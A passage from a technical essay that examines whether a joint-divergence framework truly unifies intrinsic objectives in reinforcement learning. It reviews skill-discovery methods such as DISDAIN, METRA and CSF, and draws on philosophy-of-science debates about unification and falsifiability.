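Only Mountain Car shows a benefit from information gain itself. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the agent has to discover that it can build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. In Cup Catch, random actions are enough to find the goal. In Half Cheetah, the comparison agent has no world model, so planning could explain the difference. In the maze, the baseline is random actions, which is a weak comparison.

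The implementation simplifies the divergence a great deal. Its target is a bell curve over rewards, centred on the highest possible reward, with a variance of 1. The predicted rewards also have a variance of 1, which makes the preference cost half the squared gap between the predicted reward and the maximum. For example, predicting 0 when the maximum is 1 costs 0.5 nats. The agent minimises this cost minus its information gain. (The main text of the paper reverses both signs at one point, but the appendix has them right.)

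The variance sets the relative weight of the two terms. Reducing both variances to 1/4 would quadruple the penalty for each shortfall in reward without changing the information gain. Tschantz and colleagues say that a single objective removes the need for ad hoc exploration terms, but the designer still sets the relative weight by choosing the target distribution.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) stresses that this kind of agent does not use expected free energy as its objective. The distinction makes no difference in these tasks because the two objectives differ only by the noise in the observations, which has a fixed variance and is therefore the same for every plan.

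The experiments also avoid the cancellation of information described earlier, because the target's preferences covered only rewards, even though the agents could see the true state and learned about their model from the states they visited. If the states also counted as inputs, with uniform preferences and exact inference, the information gain would cancel and leave a reward for state entropy. The Mountain Car results are therefore good evidence for adding information gain to a task reward, but not for the claim that minimising the joint divergence produces information seeking.

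### Adding information gain to skill discovery

Skill discovery can discourage an agent from exploring. Suppose an agent has 64 equally likely skills. It earns 6 bits of reward if the reverse predictor identifies its skill with certainty, and nothing if the predictor guesses evenly among all 64. The predictor has no training data for states the agent has never visited, so it will probably do badly there. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar places, even if a new one would soon make its skills easier to tell apart. Minimising the joint divergence would lead to the same problem, because the predictor's error raises the divergence.

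Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call this pessimistic exploration. Their remedy, DISDAIN, trains an ensemble of reverse predictors and adds a bonus for disagreement between them:

bonus = H( average prediction ) − average H( each prediction )

As with the ensembles described earlier, disagreement estimates an information gain, here about the predictor's parameters. The bonus is zero if every predictor gives the same two skills a probability of one half each, because those skills may really lead to the same state and more data would not help. The bonus shrinks toward zero as training brings the predictions into agreement.

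Strouse and colleagues measured the effective number of skills, which is 2 raised to the average skill reward in bits, so an average of 5 bits counts as 32 skills. In a grid world of four connected rooms with 104 states, an agent had 20 steps per episode and could learn at most 103 skills. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. These results come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. The additional skills made the agents better at reaching chosen goal states.

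A simple bonus for rarely visited states worked about as well in this grid world, so the improvement did not depend specifically on information gain. Results differed on 57 Atari games, where the agents learned from screen images and had 64 skills. Counting states was impractical there, so Strouse and colleagues used random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where a network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. They also tested an ensemble without the disagreement bonus.

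| Addition to skill discovery | Games with more skills | Games with over 5 more | Games with over 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Ensemble without the bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 28 | 2 | 1 |

Random network distillation began to harm skill learning once its bonus was about as large as the skill reward. An agent that switched at random between skills learned with DISDAIN tended to score more points than one that switched at random between skills learned without a bonus. In six games, Strouse and colleagues could easily count the places visited in an episode, and DISDAIN clearly increased that count in two of them, *H.E.R.O.* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

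Combining skill discovery with the disagreement bonus beats skill discovery alone. Strouse and colleagues did not train an agent on the bonus alone, so the experiment can't show whether the skill reward adds anything to information gain.

It also does not test the equal weights that a single divergence would give the terms. Strouse and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 10 in the grid world and by 180 in Atari. The large multiplier may partly compensate for an ensemble that underestimates its own uncertainty, since its 40 members share most of one network. Performance was not very sensitive to the multiplier, and the improvement persisted when they varied it more than tenfold.

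If the predictor's parameters count as a representation, DISDAIN resembles an application of the rule that every learned representation should have its own information gain term. But the derived term measures what future inputs would reveal about a latent, while DISDAIN measures what the skill label would reveal about the predictor once the agent has reached a state. Strouse and colleagues designed DISDAIN to fix a specific failure rather than deriving it from a joint divergence.

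*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the bonus can run out too soon. The first few skills to reach a new region supply the data that makes the predictors agree, and the other skills then no longer earn a bonus for going there. In a large environment, most skills could stay near the starting point.

### Is mutual information enough to discover skills?

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) created the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*), a common test for agents that learn without a task. An agent first trains without reward, then adapts to one of 12 simulated control tasks in three domains. None of the eight methods in the original release solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance from images. It also noted that the environment hardly changes between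 the two phases, which gives an advantage to agents that learn a world model.

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that pure exploration methods led on such benchmarks by 2023, and argues that skill discovery lagged behind because mutual information does not measure distance. If a robot leans slightly left under one skill and slightly right under another, the two skills are perfectly distinguishable and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if the robot runs across the room in opposite directions, so the objective gives no extra reward for learning to run.

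METRA, their method, replaces the KL divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For distance, they use the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. In practice, the agent learns a map φ from states to points in a small space, and each skill z is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

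( φ(s′) − φ(s) ) · z

on the condition that φ places neighbouring states no more than 1 apart. Added up over an episode, the rewards equal the distance travelled in the skill's direction. In a corridor with one skill for each direction, the agent earns 1 for ending a single step from the start and 100 for ending 100 steps away.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Agents received the robot's position and joint angles in Ant and HalfCheetah, but only small camera images in Quadruped, Humanoid and a kitchen with a robot arm. METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments, and it was the only method to discover varied ways of moving around in Quadruped and Humanoid. Methods based on mutual information left large areas unexplored, and so did CIC, which adds an exploration bonus to mutual information. This bonus brings CIC closer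 to the joint divergence, which also rewards varied inputs.

The comparison also included Plan2Explore, which Hafner and colleagues list as an information gain agent. Like the other pure exploration methods, it did reasonably well in the kitchen but failed to explore Ant and Humanoid fully. Coverage for these robots was the floor area they visited. Because a robot can keep learning from new combinations of joint angles without walking anywhere, the result shows that information gain is a poor way to make a robot travel, but it doesn't show that the agent gained little information.

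#### What made METRA work?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), dispute the explanation. They first show that METRA does not quite optimise a Wasserstein distance, because its training procedure limits the distance between neighbouring states only on average. After long training on Ant, the average squared distance was 0.9884, close to the predicted value of 1, but individual distances varied widely and some exceeded the limit.

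They then show that METRA's objective for learning φ approximates a form of the information bound. If the reverse predictor uses the same map φ, the bound gives each step the reward

( φ(s′) − φ(s) ) · z − log E exp( ( φ(s′) − φ(s) ) · z′ )

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. METRA learns φ with an approximation of both parts but trains its policy with the first part alone. Zheng and colleagues call the second part the anti-exploration term. Its effect is easy to calculate when skills are directions on a circle and the agent moves exactly in the direction of its skill.

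| Length of step under φ | Reward from the full bound (nats) | Reward from the first part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 4 |

A step of length 2 already makes the skill fairly easy to identify, so doubling the length adds only 0.40 nats to the full bound. Without the bound's second part, doubling the length doubles the reward, which gives the agent a strong incentive to keep covering more distance.

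Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features or CSF. It learns φ from the information bound directly and, like METRA, leaves the second part out of the policy's reward. On six robot tasks it performed about as well as METRA, with each method ahead on some of them. Three further experiments on Ant tested the ingredients:

- METRA worked just as well when they replaced its objective for φ with the information bound.
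- CSF failed to discover skills when they put the anti-exploration term back into the policy's reward.
- CSF also failed when they replaced the product of φ(s′) − φ(s) and z with other ways of scoring a step.

The first experiment undermines the claim that METRA needs a Wasserstein distance. The second supports Park and colleagues' practical complaint, because an agent that maximised mutual information alone still did not explore. Zheng and colleagues describe the successful reward as a lower bound on a difference between two mutual informations:

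I( step ; skill ) − I( step ; φ(s′) − φ(s) )

They conclude that METRA's gains largely fit within the mutual information framework. That is fair if the framework can include the subtracted term, but the joint divergence for skills doesn't contain that term. It adds a control term and an action cost instead. Success in the third experiment also depended on a network choice that neither derivation determines.

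These experiments test a single component of the derived objective, and none of their agents minimised the full objective. They show that skill information must be combined with another term, as the joint divergence also implies.

### Later agents

Hafner's Dreamer agents learn a world model and train their policies on sequences that the model imagines, so they would be a natural place to test the whole framework. In the image-based comparisons by Park and colleagues, however, each exploration method was a Dreamer agent with a different exploration reward. One of these rewards, from Plan2Explore, which Hafner co-wrote, is based on ensemble disagreement. Replacing information gain with another reward in these agents doesn't change the world model's objective, so such comparisons can rank exploration rewards but can't show whether learning the representation and the policy under one divergence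 is better than training them separately.

Work on skill discovery since 2025 has mostly accepted that mutual information alone is not enough. *COLLIE* (2026) says that it can lead to static behaviour, and lists remedies that include removing the anti-exploration term, using separate exploration methods and adding an entropy bonus. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still attributes limited coverage to the KL divergence, although CSF explores well with a map learned from a KL-based bound. METRA remains a standard baseline. For example, *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) tests two versions of it in mazes, one that keeps the same skill throughout and one that recalculates it at every step.

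Several newer methods also guide which skills the agent learns. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from mutual information plus action entropy, the objective behind DIAYN. It first trains an encoder on examples of movement, then has the agent imitate those examples while discovering new skills. *COLLIE* describes prior knowledge as a way to avoid unnecessary exploration.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) drops the separate phase of training without a task. The choices its agent, Wayfarer, makes in pursuit of the task help determine the experience from which it learns its representation and skills. Those skills then change what it can do next. Wayfarer uses the task to decide which parts of the world its skills should cover, whereas Hafner and colleagues suggested making task rewards optional.

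## What does the unification explain, and what does it only rename?

Hafner and colleagues can describe an agent that seeks influence, one that seeks information and one that only collects reward as minimising a joint divergence, provided they choose a suitable target for each. One objection is that this description only relabels the agents, because the choice of target already contains everything we knew about each one.

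Critics have made a similar charge against the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* accuses it of "rebranding tautology as insight". That principle inspired the joint divergence, which is just as flexible.

### Any behaviour fits some target

Hafner and colleagues concede the point on which the charge rests. They write that the KL divergence can describe any converged system (one that has settled into stable behaviour) "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target", which makes the divergence zero. In this sense, a cleaning robot that visits every room and one that stays stuck under a sofa both minimise a divergence, but nobody could specify either target without first watching the robot.

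They count this generality as an advantage over expected utility, on the grounds that every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. Strictly, a constant utility function makes every behaviour optimal, but it doesn't single out what the system does. A target equal to the system's own distribution does, because every other behaviour then has a positive divergence.

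We can use a target to predict behaviour when it stays the same while the circumstances change. Suppose an agent can freely choose between two outcomes and takes A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A target of 80 to 20 fits, but it only records what the agent did. If a third outcome, C, becomes available, an agent with a fixed target should still take A four times as often as B, however attractive C is. If it takes A only twice as often, the target was wrong. We could fit a new target to the new behaviour, but that target would again only record what the agent did.

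### Writing the agent's behaviour into the target

Hafner and colleagues use a milder version of the same move to include familiar objectives. To recover ordinary expected reward, they cancel the input entropy by multiplying the reward factor by the agent's actual distribution of inputs:

τ(x) = exp(r(x)) × p(x)

KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) = −E r(x)

This works only if the target doesn't have to sum to one. The target changes with the agent's behaviour, so rescaling it to sum to one adds a different amount, log E exp(r(x)), to each behaviour's score. With a fixed target, rescaling would add the same constant to every score and make no difference. Rescaling this target has a large effect even when an agent has only two outcomes to choose from, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.

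| Behaviour | Fixed target, rescaled (nats) | Moving target (nats) | Moving target, rescaled (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.31 | −1 | 0 |
| A 73 per cent of the time | 0 | −0.73 | 0.08 |
| A half the time | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| Always B | 1.31 | 0 | 0 |

Without rescaling, the moving target ranks the behaviours by reward. Rescaling gives a perfect score to an agent that always takes the worse outcome, because the target then matches what that agent does.

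Hafner and colleagues also recover expected reward with a sharply peaked fixed target, which avoids this problem.

Once a target may contain the actual distribution, it can produce opposite objectives. Let x be the inputs and a the actions.

| Target | Divergence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) p(a) | I(x; a) | Removes the dependence between its actions and inputs |
| p(x, a)² / ( p(x) p(a) ) | −I(x; a) | Makes the dependence as strong as possible |

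For the earlier switch and lamp, the two divergences are 0.53 and −0.53 bits. The algebra is correct in both cases, but it does not justify building one agent rather than the other.

Expected free energy enters the framework in the same way, through a target that includes actual input probabilities. In the earlier example with two screens, this change to the target makes the agent watch the clear screen instead of the noisy one. The agent minimises a joint divergence either way, so we can't use that fact alone to predict which screen it will watch.

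The target for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning contains the environment's dynamics. This is less of a problem, because the agent cannot change those dynamics, so the target stays fixed while the agent learns. The same agent would still have a different target in an environment with different dynamics.

Designers can even write a hand-tuned weight into a target, such as DIAYN's weight of 0.1 on action entropy. To reproduce this, we can keep the environment's dynamics in the target and raise the reverse predictor's probability to the tenth power at every step. The skill reward then has ten times the weight of the action entropy.

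A learned reverse predictor is a borderline case. Its parameters formally count as latents, so the target stays fixed while the predictor learns. But a flexible predictor ends up matching the actual relation between inputs and actions, and that part of the target then no longer constrains the agent. This is why the information cancels when the predictor is perfect.

### From "derive" to "categorizing"

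In a 2020 workshop abstract, Hafner and colleagues say that the framework lets them "derive" intrinsic objectives "from minimal assumptions". A full-length version has "explain" instead of "derive". The abstract of the 2022 revision is more modest, presenting an approach for "categorizing" possible objectives.

"Rename" is more accurate than "explain". Hafner and colleagues list two basic assumptions, that the agent optimises an objective and that it uses random variables to represent uncertainty, and count the choice of the KL divergence as a third. None of these refers to influence, learning or skills. To get empowerment, the designer also has to treat actions as latents, put a reverse predictor in the target and choose preferences over inputs. If the designer uses a fixed prior over actions and the environment's dynamics instead of the reverse predictor, the result is action entropy.

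Classifying objectives by latent and target can still be useful because it shows which combinations researchers have already tried. Hafner and colleagues suggest looking for new objectives among unexplored latent structures.

### When does shared mathematics explain?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about Bayesian cognitive science, which models perception, reasoning and action as updating probabilities. Colombo and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation* (2017), argue that the field owes its unity to its mathematics rather than to a hypothesis that one kind of mechanism produces all these phenomena.

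The main example is a formula for combining two noisy measurements. Suppose someone estimates the height of a block as 50 mm by sight, with a variance of 1, and 55 mm by touch, with a variance of 4. Weighting each measurement by its reliability (one divided by its variance) gives a combined estimate of 51 mm. Its variance is 0.8, lower than for either sense alone.

In 2002, Ernst and Banks found that people combine sight and touch in nearly this way. Other researchers successfully applied the same kind of model to sight and hearing, and to reaching movements. In 2001, Sorkin and colleagues had already used such a model for groups of three to ten people deciding together whether a noisy display contained a signal, treating each person as one sense. The model predicted the groups' accuracy well, except that performance tended to fall as groups grew, which the researchers attributed to members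 making less effort.

A committee and a brain can therefore follow the same equation without working in the same way. The equation describes how each combines its information, but not what neurons or committee members do to combine it. Colombo and Hartmann point out that the experimenters said little about mechanisms, and that one pair explicitly treated the visual system as a black box.

#### Fewer basic facts

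Philip Kitcher's account of explanation is more favourable to unification. On his view, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of facts we have to accept as basic. Colombo and Hartmann take no position on whether Bayesian models explain in this sense.

The joint divergence partly meets Kitcher's standard. It provides one pattern of derivation, in which we choose the latents and the target and then expand the divergence. For empowerment, however, the number of basic facts stays about the same, because we replace the assumption that an agent seeks influence with the assumption that its target contains a reverse predictor. The divergence does better with hidden states, because a single choice of latent and target gives terms for both representation learning and information gain, as long as the agent's beliefs respond to future inputs.

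#### Causes

Many explanations in cognitive science describe part of the mechanism that produces a phenomenon. It is easier to check whether an explanation does this for an artificial agent, because its designers wrote the training objective. DIAYN's skills result from the reward its designers programmed, and rewriting that reward as a divergence afterwards doesn't add another cause. For an agent trained to minimise the joint divergence, however, that divergence would be part of the causal explanation.

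Colombo and Hartmann still think unification can help researchers find mechanisms. In an experiment they describe, Fetsch and colleagues trained macaques to use visual motion and their sense of balance to judge whether they were heading left or right. The formula for combining measurements suggested that neurons might add the two signals, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Recordings from a brain area that receives both signals confirmed this. An existing neural model had predicted fixed weights, and the comparison showed which of its assumptions needed revising.

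The joint divergence could lead to experiments of this kind. If an animal sets its beliefs and actions by minimising one quantity, changing what it wants should shift its beliefs even when the evidence stays the same, just as the earlier robot became too confident that its battery was full. Hafner and colleagues propose modelling natural agents as divergence minimisers, but they don't suggest this test.

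#### Shared words

A common vocabulary can also make a theory look more unified than it is. In *Unification by Fiat*, Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) examine predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. They say that a unifying theory should be general, simple, systematic and homogeneous. A theory is homogeneous if its claims are connected closely enough that a single fact could disprove them together.

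They find that researchers use the theory's technical terms too loosely. "Precision", for example, is the inverse of a signal's variance, but various papers equate it with attention, trust, salience or a feeling of confidence. These papers seem to support the same theory, although they may be explaining different things.

The joint divergence is strong on generality but weaker on homogeneity. If empowerment turned out to be useless for robots, we would learn little about information gain. "Empowerment" also has more than one meaning here. The derived quantity measures the influence an agent exerts, whereas the original measures the influence it could exert, so an experiment that supports one doesn't automatically support the other.

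*Mechanistic unity of the predictive mind* defends a weaker kind of unity, in which the brain is a collection of different predictive mechanisms that share a functional pattern. A similar description seems to fit the agents that Hafner and colleagues list, which use different algorithms but have objectives of a similar form.

### Is a framework useless if it fits everything?

In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) argue that a good theory must rule things out. If researchers can adjust a theory to fit any result, including results that never occur, a good fit provides little evidence for it. They would call such a theory a computational framework, a tool for building models.

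One of their examples concerns vision. Supporters of predictive processing noted that what an object is doesn't depend on where it is, and said this explains why the brain has separate pathways for "what" and "where". In 2021, other researchers presented evidence for a third pathway, specialised for social perception. Supporters could add a third independent factor to their explanation, but the theory had not predicted one.

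Miłkowski and Litwin also discuss the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. Modellers often take it to mean that any behaviour is optimal given the right prior beliefs and preferences, though a footnote warns that the theorem may not support such a broad reading. A freely chosen target gives the joint divergence the same flexibility.

Defenders of the free energy principle accept that it is general. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) describes the mathematics built on it as a formal version of a truism about what systems do on average, and as a way to model any "thing" as if it were making inferences. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) suggests judging such a principle by the advances it leads to. The principle of least action, for example, unified classical mechanics and helped physicists reach results such as Noether's theorem, which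 links symmetries to conserved quantities.

A general principle can't replace a specific hypothesis. A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* points out that Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything, so it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen as a consequence of it. Similarly, minimising some divergence doesn't explain why an agent opens a cupboard, since an agent that left it shut would minimise one too. The explanation has to come from the particular target and the agent's beliefs about the cupboard.

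Other frameworks can also cover many cases. *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, 2018) argues that the Bayesian approach is no more unifying than its alternatives. One could also write all the objectives discussed here as rewards, if a reward may depend on the agent's beliefs and policy, but few people would call that a discovery about agents.

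### What a fixed target rules out

The best defence of the joint divergence is that designers don't have to use all this freedom. They can choose the latents and a class of models in advance, use an ordinary probability model as the target, perhaps with a fixed reward factor, and then keep that target unchanged. These choices determine the terms in the objective and their weights. If the agent spends too long watching static, for example, the designer cannot simply cut the weight on input entropy to 0.1.

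#### Connections between methods

Hafner and colleagues also relate methods that look quite different. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, or latent, and learns to reconstruct the image from it. Contrastive learning trains a network to pick out the matching pair of input and latent from several candidates. Both maximise the information bound, but reconstruction predicts inputs from latents, while contrastive learning compares the possibilities in the space of latents. A reverse predictor for skills also predicts latents from inputs, so a technique that works for images might work for skills. The earlier analysis of the skill-discovery method METRA used a connection of this kind to produce a simpler method, but that analysis needed only the information bound, not the joint divergence.

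They also say that their framework explains two training tricks: increasing the variance of an autoencoder's reconstructions during training, and adjusting the temperature in contrastive learning, which controls how sharply the network separates the candidates. Researchers already knew that these tricks helped, so the explanation came after the fact.

#### Advice that could fail

Hafner and colleagues take a greater risk in recommending that input entropy be added to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Suppose one action always produces the same reading and a reward of 1, while another produces one of four equally likely readings and no reward.

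| Agent | Takes the rewarded action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy | 73 per cent of the time | 0.73 |
| The same, plus input entropy | 40 per cent of the time | 0.40 |

The second agent gives up almost half its reward for the variety of the four readings. In a task where the reward is hard to find, the same incentive for variety might lead the agent to find it sooner. Experiments can show how often this incentive helps or hurts.

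Some of their other recommendations could also fail in practice. They advise designers to measure empowerment over whole sequences of inputs, train representations together with the policy, and give every learned representation its own information gain term. An agent built this way might do worse than one built differently.

### One notation without one objective

Two years before the workshop paper, Biehl and colleagues compared several intrinsic objectives without claiming that they all come from a single objective. They found that active inference combines four things a designer could choose separately: a way of updating beliefs, an approximation that makes the updating practical, a score for each plan and a rule for choosing an action from the scores.

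In their reconstruction, the agent first works out what to believe about the consequences of each possible action sequence. An intrinsic objective is a function that turns those beliefs into a score. The function can be expected free energy, empowerment, knowledge seeking or predictive information, which is how much past inputs reveal about future ones. The rest of the agent can stay the same when the function changes.

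For example, an agent might have to choose between a familiar room with four doors and a closed cupboard that is equally likely to contain either of two objects. The room offers 2 bits of empowerment and no information gain. If the agent can look inside the cupboard but do nothing else with it, the cupboard offers 1 bit of information gain and no empowerment. An empowerment maximiser goes to the room, and a knowledge seeker opens the cupboard. The two agents have the same beliefs and differ only in how they score the options.

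The notation also uses separate symbols for a hidden state and the agent's estimate of it. This would have helped in the earlier example of the coin under a cup, where the sign of the information gain depended on whether z meant the coin's position or the agent's guess.

Biehl and colleagues concluded that, at least formally, other intrinsic objectives can replace expected free energy in active inference. Their comparison doesn't imply that an agent should pursue several objectives at once, or how it should weight them. A joint divergence with a fixed target does, so Hafner and colleagues make a stronger claim that could be wrong in more ways. But if the designer may change the target to suit each agent, the joint divergence is also just notation.

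### Three kinds of claim

The main claims about the joint divergence fall into three groups, which need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The divergence equals input mismatch plus belief error | Derived | The chain rule |
| With fixed data, minimising it is variational inference | Derived | The agent cannot affect its inputs |
| Actions and skills contribute terms only for the future | Derived | Past actions count as interventions |
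| Realised empowerment appears as a term | Derived | Actions are latents and the target has a reverse predictor |
| Information gain appears as a term | Derived | The agent's beliefs respond to future inputs |
| Any converged system minimises a joint divergence | True by choice of target | The target is the system's own distribution |
| Expected reward is a special case | True by choice of target | The target contains the agent's own input distribution and isn't rescaled |
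| Expected free energy is a special case | True by choice of target | The target contains actual input probabilities |
| Training perception and action together works better | Empirical, untested | A comparison with separate training |
| Every representation should have an information gain term | Empirical, untested as a general rule | Whether adding the term improves agents |
| Adding input entropy improves maximum-entropy agents | Empirical, untested in this form | Whether the variety is useful or only noise |
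| Expressive world models lead to large niches and make task rewards optional | Empirical, untested | How such agents behave over long periods |

Existing experiments are relevant to some of the claims in the last group, but none compares a full joint divergence with versions that omit or reweight terms. Hafner and colleagues also leave open whether other divergences would be easier to minimise or give better results when the agent cannot reach its target.

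The table omits the unification's best-known claim, that minimising the divergence to an expressive target maximises mutual information, because it is false in general. The noisy room described earlier is a counterexample.
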